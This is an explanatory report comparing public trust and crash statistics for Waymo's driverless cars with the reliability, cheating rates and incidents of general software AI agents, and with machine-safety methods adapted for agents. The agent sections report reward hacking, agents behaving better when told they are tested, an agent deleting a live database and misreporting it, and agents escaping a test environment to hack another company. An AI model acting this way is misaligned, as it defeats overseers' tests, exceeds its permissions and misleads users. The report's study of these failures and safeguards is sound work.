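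Kelley Blue Book reported that only 15% of drivers in 2022 and 9% in 2024 said they would trust a self-driving car. The share was 13% in 2025. F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) presents the latest fall in fear, from 66% to 61%, as a slight improvement. However, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (Puma, 2025) gives a sample of 888 drivers and a margin of error of 4.4 points, so chance alone could explain the five-point change if the 2024 sample was about as large.

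More recent surveys ask about comfort instead of fear, with similar results. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026, and *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports that 71% would be uncomfortable riding in one and only 7% would be very or extremely comfortable. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* reports a similar result for Britain, where 73% of people were uneasy about driverless cars.

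### Waymo's crashes and the human benchmark

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes how many fewer crashes they had than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The approximate counts below are calculated from Waymo's percentages and differences in crash numbers, and they include crashes that were someone else's fault.

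| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag went off in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |

The gap is too wide to be due to chance, even though three is a small count. The usual 95% range for a count of three is about 0.6 to 8.8, and even nine serious crashes would be 84% fewer than 58.

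The comparison depends on how Waymo's researchers calculate the "expected" column. They start with police records of crashes in the counties where Waymo's cars operate. They keep only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo uses, leave out freeways, and divide the number of crashes by the miles that people drove there. Then they give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. The human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be a poor basis for comparison.

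They also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100 miles. Waymo's rate is calculated the second way, so comparing it with a city's total crashes divided by total miles driven makes Waymo look almost twice as bad as it is.

Police records miss many crashes by human drivers, while a driverless operator must report even minor ones to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without this adjustment, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to 74%. The other two rows don't include this adjustment,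 so they probably understate how often humans crash.

The advantage also varies with the type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes, where the benchmark predicts 404. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169. Rear-end crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, though the published totals don't show how often the Waymo was the car in front.

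### Objections to the company's figures

Waymo chose the method and profits from a good result. It responds that scientific journals have reviewed the method and that anyone can repeat the calculation, because the crash reports are public and it publishes its mileage. That is a better answer than most companies could give about their robots, but outsiders still need to check the mileage, which comes from Waymo alone.

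*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the mileage problem by comparing only the mix of crash types. If driverless cars are especially good at avoiding one type of crash, that type should make up a smaller share of their crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The paper applies this idea to data from 2021 to 2024 for every driverless operator that reports to NHTSA, and finds a pattern consistent with Waymo's results for intersection and single-vehicle crashes. The method can't show that driverless cars crash less overall, because the mix of crash types doesn't measure how often cars crash.

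Insurance claims offer another check on safety, because they depend partly on who was liable. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the comparison was with people driving newer cars with modern safety features, so better cars explain little of the gap. The reinsurer Swiss Re led the study but worked with Waymo, so the findings are only partly independent.

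Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete, and in some respects they are. When Waymo can't get a police report in time, it marks the severity of the crash as unknown, so the count of three serious crashes could rise. The data also exclude any crash in which nothing touches the Waymo, even if another driver swerved to avoid it. Police data on human drivers leave out such bystander cars too, so the comparison is fair, but both datasets miss some of the harm.

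Quartz (2026) reports a different objection, that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The results are therefore evidence about city streets without much snow, and a Waymo could do much worse in a Minnesota blizzard. The comparison with human drivers is also looser than Quartz suggests when it describes them as travelling identical routes in the same period. The benchmark adjusts for area but not for time of day, and crash rates are higher late at night.

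Another objection is that robotaxis often drive empty between passengers, so there are fewer people on board to hurt. Waymo answers that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and the fall in airbag crashes is just as large as the fall in injuries. That seems convincing. A further objection is that Waymo's cars can get help from remote staff in confusing situations. The safety record therefore includes the effect of human help, and nobody can tell from these figures how the software would perform without it.

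Waymo claims more in its publicity than its data support. In September 2026 it called the results "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided injury. The 841 is an estimate of injury crashes avoided, rather than people, and it depends on an adjustment for unreported crashes. Without that adjustment, the estimate would be about 510.

### How much driving would show that deaths are rare?

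A clean record is weak evidence when the harm is rare anyway. Suppose that a car has a chance p of killing someone in each mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To be 95% confident that p is below some value, we look for the p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The same rule gave the upper limit on injuries from a robot arm that had completed 300,000 cycles safely.

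Waymo's cars had no serious crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta, so the published reduction is 100% in both cities, but the Atlanta result is less certain because the cars drove far fewer miles there. In Los Angeles they drove 67.1 million miles, which puts the upper limit on their serious crash rate at 0.045 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta they drove only 8.6 million miles, and the upper limit is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22. The Atlanta result is therefore compatible with Waymo's cars having a higher serious crash rate than human drivers.

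Deaths are much rarer. At a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the driving needed is:

3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles without a death

Waymo's total is almost exactly that, but one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The cars would need to drive 550 million miles without a death to show that they were twice as safe as human drivers.

Waymo says it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison of deaths, and its main results combine deaths with serious injuries. Only about three crashes fall in the combined group, so the death rate depends heavily on how many people died in them. The rate would be zero if nobody did, but 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about the same as the human figure, if each crash killed one person. The human figure also covers all American roads, including the freeways and country roads that the Waymo comparison leaves out.

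Cars with 95% fewer serious crashes probably also kill fewer people than human drivers do, because fatal and serious crashes have many of the same causes. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results make a lower death rate more likely, though Waymo ran the simulation itself.

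Software updates make Waymo's record weaker evidence about its current version, because the 271.3 million miles cover many versions. The same would be true of updates to a humanoid's balance software. The total grew by about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, and at that pace a single version would need about 16 months without a death to show that it matches the human death rate. Waymo would probably have replaced it by then. Engineers therefore have to judge a new version before it has a record, using simulations, test drives and hazard analysis. The same statistical problem applies to software agents, whose makers also change them often.

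### Would a ride change people's minds?

Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, argues that people resist self-driving cars partly because they believe they drive better than average. Someone who believes this has little reason to care that a robotaxi is safer than the average driver.

The belief is sometimes correct. The human benchmark includes drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver may well be safer than the benchmark. Waymo would like to compare its cars with unimpaired drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. Still, a driver with half the average rate of injury crashes would have almost three times Waymo's rate, and only someone with less than a fifth of the average rate would do better than the car.

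Riding in a self-driving car might persuade people who aren't persuaded by safety statistics. A spokesman for AAA Idaho expects some of the fear to fade as people try the cars. In the Pew survey, 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be very or extremely comfortable in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. But the riders, like people who seek out a humanoid robot, were probably more comfortable to begin with. Researchers could test whether riding itself makes people more comfortable by offering free rides to a random half of a group of volunteers and later surveying everyone, including those who turned the ride down.

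Even if riding explained the whole difference, most riders are still not very comfortable. Few people have ridden in a self-driving car. Bishop puts the share at 5% of American adults, while Batur and Pendyala, in *America Meets the Self-Driving Car*, found about 7%. Having the cars nearby doesn't seem to be enough to make most people use or trust them. In Los Angeles County, where robotaxis are common in some districts, only 5% of 1,280 residents surveyed had recently used one and most doubted their safety, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).

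### The same car with a human in charge

Self-driving cars have a physical body, a public record and a job that everyone understands, yet the public in most of these surveys does not trust them as academic AI experts in Germany do, who saw little risk in them as early as 2023. This suggests that a physical body is not enough to earn AI the public's trust.

People seem to want a human in control. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) draws on yearly surveys of about 2,000 people, who first watched a video about the levels of automation. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver stays responsible. At Level 4, the car drives itself under some conditions, as a Waymo does, and at Level 5 it could do so anywhere. Between 2019 and 2025, drivers' trust that Level 2 would make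 a crash less likely rose, while their trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell. In 2025, 81% were very or extremely concerned about a malfunction at Level 5, compared with 47% at Level 2.

A Level 2 car weighs as much and hits as hard as a Level 5 car would, so the car's body can't explain why people view them differently. A safety record can't explain it either, because no Level 5 car exists. The AAA Foundation suspects that news coverage has shaped opinion, including reports of robotaxis passing stopped school buses and driving through police scenes. These are real failures, but most aren't counted in crash rates because nobody gets hit.

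Drivers were most comfortable with full automation in subways and trains, and that comfort grew over the same years in which their comfort with automated robotaxis, buses and private cars declined. A train is far heavier than a car, but it can't leave its track, and hardly anyone walks in front of it. This fits the idea that people trust a machine more when its task and surroundings are fixed, although passengers are also used to someone else driving the train.

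## How reliable are general software agents, and what harm have their failures done?

General software agents can now finish some programming tasks that would take a skilled person a week, but they often fail at shorter ones and do worse at work that calls for judgement. Some also cheat. Some harmful failures are well documented, but there is no public record of how many tasks agents carry out, so nobody can calculate a harm rate like the ones for industrial robots and driverless cars.

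### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The simplest measure of an agent is its success rate on one try, which researchers call pass@1. When each task is run k times, pass@k is the share of tasks the agent completes at least once, and pass^k is the share it completes every time. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of autonomous agents, treats pass@k as an upper bound on performance and pass^k as a lower bound. A wide gap between them means the agent can do a task but often fails to.

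Pass@k suits a programmer who can run an agent five times and keep the best result. But for a firm whose agent closes dormant accounts, pass^k matters more, because a good run for one customer doesn't make up for a bad run for another.

If runs were independent, pass^k would simply be pass@1 multiplied by itself k times. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that real runs often depart from this. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from a nonprofit that tests AI models, contains a good example. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose that it succeeds half the time on each of the mixed tasks. Over six tries:

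pass@1 = 1/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) = 50%

pass^6 = 1/3 + (1/3 × 1/64) ≈ 34%

pass@6 = 1/3 + (1/3 × 63/64) ≈ 66%

If runs were independent, an agent with a 50% success rate would succeed six times in a row on only 1.6% of tasks. GPT-5 was therefore far more consistent than its success rate suggests. It was unreliable mostly because it could do some tasks and not others, which is easier to manage if an employer can find out beforehand which are which. Finding this out is practical for a fixed set of jobs, but people keep giving a general agent new ones.

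Rabanser and colleagues also distinguish between consistency in outcomes, in the steps taken, and in costs. Unlike a robot arm, an agent may close an account correctly ten times but take different steps each time, and on one occasion those steps might include accessing the payroll folder.

Many researchers don't measure consistency. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which uses ten runs on each of 500 tasks, criticizes papers for often reporting only pass@1 (the success rate on a single attempt), and too often from one run. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) proposes sorting tasks into those an agent always, sometimes and never completes, as METR did for GPT-5.

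The result also depends on how strictly the researchers mark the work. *Claw-Eval* ranks models by how many tasks they pass in all three attempts, with a pass mark of 0.75. Raising the mark to 0.80 hardly changes the ranking (a correlation of 0.93, where 1 means the same order), but raising it to 0.90 changes it noticeably (0.74). The most dependable model may therefore be a different one when the work must meet a stricter standard.

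### A hundred steps in a row

Small error rates add up over the steps of a long task. If errors are independent and any error ruins the task, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task (0.99¹⁰⁰). To complete 90% of such tasks, it would have to get 99.9% of its steps right.

This calculation is too pessimistic for an agent that notices its mistakes. A coding agent can run its program, read the error message and try again. If it repairs four errors out of five, only 0.2% of steps leave a lasting error, and its chance of completing the task more than doubles:

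0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

But an agent can only repair errors it can undo. Suppose one error in ten is permanent, such as deleting a file with no backup, and the agent repairs all the others. It will complete about 90% of its 100-step tasks and do permanent damage in almost 10%. Getting better at repairs won't reduce that 10%. For this reason, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that test reports include the severity of errors, how often the agent recovered, and how long it took to return to safety. It also recommends setting minimum acceptable results before testing.

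Errors often come in clusters too. Suppose an agent misunderstands one task in 100 and gets every step of it wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other 99. It still gets 99% of its steps right, but completes 99% of its tasks instead of 37%. We therefore can't tell much about how an agent will do on long tasks from its success rate per step unless we also know how its errors are distributed.

Clusters of errors are more dangerous when they extend across many tasks. An agent that misunderstands what counts as a dormant account will wrongly close the account of every customer who fits its mistaken definition. A second agent may not catch the mistake. If two independent checkers each miss 1% of errors, both will miss only one error in 10,000, but two copies of the same model with the same blind spot could both miss one in 100.

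### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define the 50% horizon as the time humans typically take over tasks that an AI model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and runs the agent six times on each. It then fits a curve to the agent's success rate:

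success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (human time ÷ 50% horizon)ᵇ)

The exponent b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures how difficult a task is, and agents usually finish several times faster than a human would.

The 80% horizon is the length of task that an agent completes four times out of five. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* argues that this figure is more useful than the 50% horizon for deciding how much work to give an agent without review. It is also much shorter. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

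Those two figures imply that b is about 0.81. Extrapolating from this would give GPT-5 a 99% horizon of roughly 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and the results would depend heavily on its method. By the 3/n rule, it takes about 300 runs without a failure to show that an agent fails at one kind of task less than 1% of the time.

The curve is also smoother than the data. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

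METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length has been doubling every 3.6 months. If Astra succeeded at half of 40-hour tasks and its success rate fell with task length in the same way as GPT-5's, it would succeed at 80% of tasks that take a human about seven hours and 99% of tasks that take about nine minutes.

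The 40-hour figure is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long humans take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 40 hours into 17 or 92. The rapid improvement is therefore much better established than any single horizon.

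METR's new tests also include work that a computer can't grade automatically, and agents did worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged AI evaluations designed by models and found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Work that someone would accept

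Code can pass its tests and still be too messy for other programmers to want to maintain. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, tests whether the people who run an open-source project would accept an agent's change. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 such maintainers helped build the first version in 2026, with about 40 hours of effort per task. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the next version, in which the agent got a copy of the project and worked alone to fix one real issue. The graders then ran tests the agent hadn't seen and checked the change against the maintainers' list of requirements, which included not breaking other features and following the project's conventions.

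Cognition reported that even the most capable models of the time struggled with the first version of FrontierCode. A change can fix the fault and still fail on style. A change that fails also does no harm if a maintainer reviews it first, so FrontierCode measures reliability but hardly measures safety.

Agents' success rates inside AI companies vary widely by task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how its researchers use agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on the training of new models but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

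Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such figures undermine forecasts based on METR's tests. He estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. That is 133 times what OpenAI sees in its own work and 177 times what Google sees, which implies horizons of about 12 and nine minutes.

Part of this gap comes from the way the figures are compared. The 26.7 hours are an extrapolation from a different index of AI ability, and the ratios fall to 33 and 41 when Naam compares the same models. Some of the companies' tasks may also be impossible. If one task in ten is, an agent that completes 90% of the rest scores only 81%, barely enough to count towards an 80% horizon.

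OpenAI's two results suggest that task length isn't the main cause of failure. Success falls from 80% to 46% as tasks grow from 12 minutes to two hours or more, but the drop should be steeper if length caused most failures. Unclear instructions or missing background could make an agent fail at a short task as easily as at a long one.

### Doubts that newer models have overtaken

The objection that agents can't handle more than a few hours of work relies on old results. In January 2026, the longest 50% horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, then predicted about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was far too low, because METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The plausible range for that model was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours,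 because the tests had too few long tasks. The November result of about a week matches the upper end of her January forecast.

GPT-5's 25-minute horizon at 80% success is out of date for the same reason, as is the split between tasks it always completed and tasks it never completed. Newer agents may be either more or less consistent than GPT-5.

The doubt about judgement is better supported because it rests on evidence from current models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two that rank highest on its index of AI ability. These tasks involved research and writing, so an agent that failed them could still be good enough for work such as sorting invoices.

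### What counts as cheating

An agent may appear to succeed by cheating, which means finding a way to earn a good score without doing the job properly. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR checks its runs for cheating and corrects the scores, but a benchmark without such checks can count a cheat as a success and make the agent look more reliable than it is.

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures cheating in 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating included tampering with the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

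In one case, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report this. The agent met its target, so a simple test of success would have passed it.

The table shows seven of the models. The figures for Fable 5.2 and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

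| Model | Company | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating rates vary so widely between models that a general statement about whether agents cheat means little. Even among Google's models, the rates differ by a factor of almost eight. The percentages also count every cheat equally, so they don't show whether a model mostly took harmless shortcuts or mostly destroyed other people's files.

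Other tests give different rates for the same models. Gray Swan found that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that on another benchmark, still in development, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. A cheating rate measures how a model responds to the temptations in a particular test, and nobody knows how often real work offers similar ones.

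Models may also behave better when they know someone is testing them. In one environment built to tempt agents to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment in a single environment, but it gives a reason to suspect that low cheating rates in tests could understate how often agents cheat in real use.

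*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, agents had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system without breaking the rules. Five models each attempted 475 runs. Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat in 7.8% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 14.1%, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). Some agents searched the internet for published answers, and others attacked systems outside the task. Asking the models whether they had cheated, or reading their written reasoning, didn't reveal every case.

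### Three incidents

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the business-software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. By his account, he had told the agent to change nothing without his approval. But the agent still had permission to alter the live database, and it deleted records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It also wrongly told him that he couldn't reverse the deletion. The lasting loss was small because Lemkin ignored the agent and restored the data from a working backup. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to keep test databases separate from live ones.

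A much more serious failure came a year later. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents' limited job didn't contain the damage, because they pursued an ordinary goal, scoring well on a test, by breaking into another company's computers.

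In a milder case from AISI's own tests, a setup mistake had made one task impossible, but the agent kept trying. It wrote and ran a program that contacted an internet service outside AISI's systems, which set off a security alert. According to 茄子, the attempt caused no damage and leaked no data, and AISI then strengthened its security. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* also describes agents taking unauthorised actions online in a British evaluation.

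The impossible task in AISI's test resembles the jams and stoppages behind many robot deaths, because in both cases the normal routine had broken down. With a robot arm, it is usually a worker who then enters the danger zone, whereas in AISI's test the agent itself went outside the permitted area.

### Incident records without a denominator

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the closest thing to an injury register for agents, lists 44 cases in which an agent knowingly acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone about it. In five, the agent took steps that might have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

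We can't tell from the list how often such incidents happen. METR selected 18 of them from its own tests because they seemed especially interesting, out of more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. Two came anonymously from companies. The other 24 came from public documents, and METR believes most of those happened in real use. If the agents involved had carried out a million tasks in real use, the 24 incidents would come to one in about 42,000 tasks. With a billion tasks, the rate would be one in about 42 million, and no published figure shows which total is closer.

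Companies that disclose more also look worse. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. This difference largely reflects what the two companies publish and is almost no evidence of whose agents are more dangerous. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose. Driverless car operators, by contrast, must report even minor crashes to the American road-safety regulator, and Waymo also publishes its mileage.

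METR grades severity on two scales, one for how far the agent exceeded its task and one for how hard it tried to hide this. Both measure the agent's conduct, not how much money or data anyone lost or how long recovery took. An agent that secretly read one harmless file could therefore rank above an agent that openly wiped a hospital's appointment system.

METR's list doesn't include honest mistakes. It would leave out an agent that deleted the records of 10,000 active customers because it misread "dormant" and thought its user wanted them gone. Broader collections, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, can include such accidents, but they depend largely on news reports, and journalists are unlikely to hear about a firm that quietly restores its records from a backup. Robot injury records also miss many cases, but a worker's death leaves a death certificate,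 and a broken hand usually leaves a medical bill.

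## Which methods of machine safety carry over to software agents?

Most methods of machine safety have a useful counterpart for software agents, and these counterparts work best when the agent has a narrow job. Hard limits that the agent can't change carry over well, but the protective stop carries over badly because halting an agent doesn't undo what it has already done.

| On a machine | For an agent | Main weakness |
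|---|---|---|
| Limit on force and speed | Limit on permissions and spending | Small losses add up |
| Fence | Separate accounts and data | The agent may get through it |
| Protective stop | Halt and undo | Some actions are permanent |
| Assessment of the application | Assessment of the deployment | The job can change with every request |
| Rated safety controller | Check that doesn't rely on the model | Nobody can state how often it will fail |

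### Limits on permissions and spending

An integrator limits a robot arm's force to what a worker's chest or hand can bear. Similarly, a firm can cap an agent's payments at an amount the firm can afford to lose, or let the agent read files but not delete them. Withholding a permission is more dependable than a cap because an agent that can't delete files won't delete the wrong one, even if it badly misunderstands its instructions. Rounding off a sharp edge is likewise more dependable than adding a sensor.

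Spending limits need more care than force limits because payments add up, whereas ten gentle bumps from a robot arm don't add up to a broken rib. An agent with a limit of $5,000 per payment could still send out $18 million in an hour if it made one payment a second, so the firm also has to limit the daily total.

A robot arm's motors and reach limit the harm it can do, even if every safety setting is wrong, but software has no such limit. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes layers of protection for AI agents, one of which keeps physical force below a maximum and stops the system if necessary. This layer would help with a robot, but an agent that emails out patient records exerts no force, and the recipients can copy the records any number of times. The best protection against such a leak is to withhold the records from the agent.

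### Separate accounts and data

Isolation is the software version of a fence. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) sorts existing defences by five boundaries, including the boundary between an agent and its tools and the boundary between agents. The Replit agent had no such boundary between test data and live records.

A fence keeps people away from a robot arm, but it doesn't have to stop the arm from trying to escape. Software agents sometimes do try, as when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. A barrier around an agent therefore has to withstand a capable attacker, which requires computer security more than machine guarding.

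Strangers can also influence an agent from outside the barrier. An agent that handles email has to read what people send it, and some messages may contain text designed to mislead it. A robot that loads a lathe may receive bent or dirty metal blanks, but nobody has tampered with them to make the robot fail.

### Halting and undoing

Stopping a robot arm with a light curtain usually ends the danger, but halting a software agent only prevents further actions. According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), a program can always restore an agent's own information to an earlier state but can only partly reverse the agent's effects on the world. Reading a file needs no reversal, and renaming one is easy to reverse. The paper calls an action irreversible if no remedy exists or the remedy costs too much.

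Some systems pair each action with a second one that compensates for it, such as a refund for a charge. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system whose "Undo Agent" keeps a list of completed actions and can reverse them. But compensation has limits. If an agent discloses a diagnosis to a colleague, an apology won't make the colleague forget it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, calls rollback the rarest capability among the systems it covers. The ability to undo outside effects, such as payments and deletions, is even rarer.

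Halting can also cause damage. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, warns that even a robot may create a hazard if it stops halfway through an action. He recommends that engineers approve ways for the robot to exit each action, then test them by withdrawing its authorisation at random moments.

The same test would suit an agent that makes payments. Suppose the agent halts after the bank has accepted a payment but before the agent has recorded it. If the firm then restores the agent to an earlier state, the agent will find the invoice unpaid and pay it again. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) cites a system that prevents such repeats by keeping a separate record of irreversible effects. The agent therefore needs to keep working briefly to reach a safe state, like a humanoid that has to kneel before it shuts down. It has to finish or cancel the current payment, record the result and start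 nothing new.

### Accidents in which every part works

Risk assessment carries over to software agents better than stopping does, partly because one of its main methods applies even when no part breaks. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) treats safety as a control problem, in which accidents happen when nothing keeps a system within safe limits, even if every part works, as on the Mars Polar Lander.

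Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators had replaced a reactor's catalyst and were warming the reactor with liquid ethylbenzene to restart it. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. Everyone had believed that the two couldn't react, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had retested it.

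Liquid in a nearby vessel then rose too high, so an automatic protection system closed the route to the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas. This kept liquid out of the flare but also trapped the gas. The pressure rose until the reactor exploded, even though the protection devices had all worked as designed.

An agent's tools can combine in the same way. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, imagine a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why, violating the user's privacy even though all three tools worked.

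Doshi and colleagues apply Leveson's hazard analysis method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to this agent. They start with what each affected person values, such as privacy or prompt notice of a change, and ask how the agent could violate it. From the answers they derive precise rules. For example, no email may contain information that should be kept private from its recipient, and the agent must notify every participant after it moves a meeting. Under the rules, some actions are blocked, some are required, harmless ones are allowed automatically, and doubtful ones need the user's confirmation.

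They then used a program to search a simplified mathematical model of the system for ways to break the rules. When the rules were not enforced, the search quickly found a case where private data leaked into an email. When they were enforced, it found no violations within its limits, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This shows that the rules are consistent and leave the agent useful, but the researchers had not yet built the program that would enforce them on real agents.

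They chose an agent with one job because precise safety requirements are hard to write for a general one. Experts miss hazards even in a fixed installation. Leveson describes a fertiliser plant where an experienced team using HAZOP, an older method, produced 436 actions but missed a valve problem that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. She uses the case to argue for STPA, which she developed, but it also suggests that any list of hazards may be incomplete.

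An assessment also goes out of date, as it did at Moerdijk when the catalyst changed. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that an AI system's behaviour varies with its prompts and that its risks shift when developers retrain it or connect it to other software. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises much of the work on AI safety cases for paying too little attention to hazards over a system's whole life. A firm should therefore reassess a deployment after introducing a new model or tool, as it would after fitting a new gripper to a robot arm.

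### A check that doesn't depend on the model

A robot arm's safety controller can stop the arm without any information about its task. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes a general form of this idea, the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, verified controller can override a more capable, unverified one. For an AI agent that makes payments, a short, ordinary program could refuse any transfer that exceeds a limit or goes to an unapproved account, without having to interpret the invoice.

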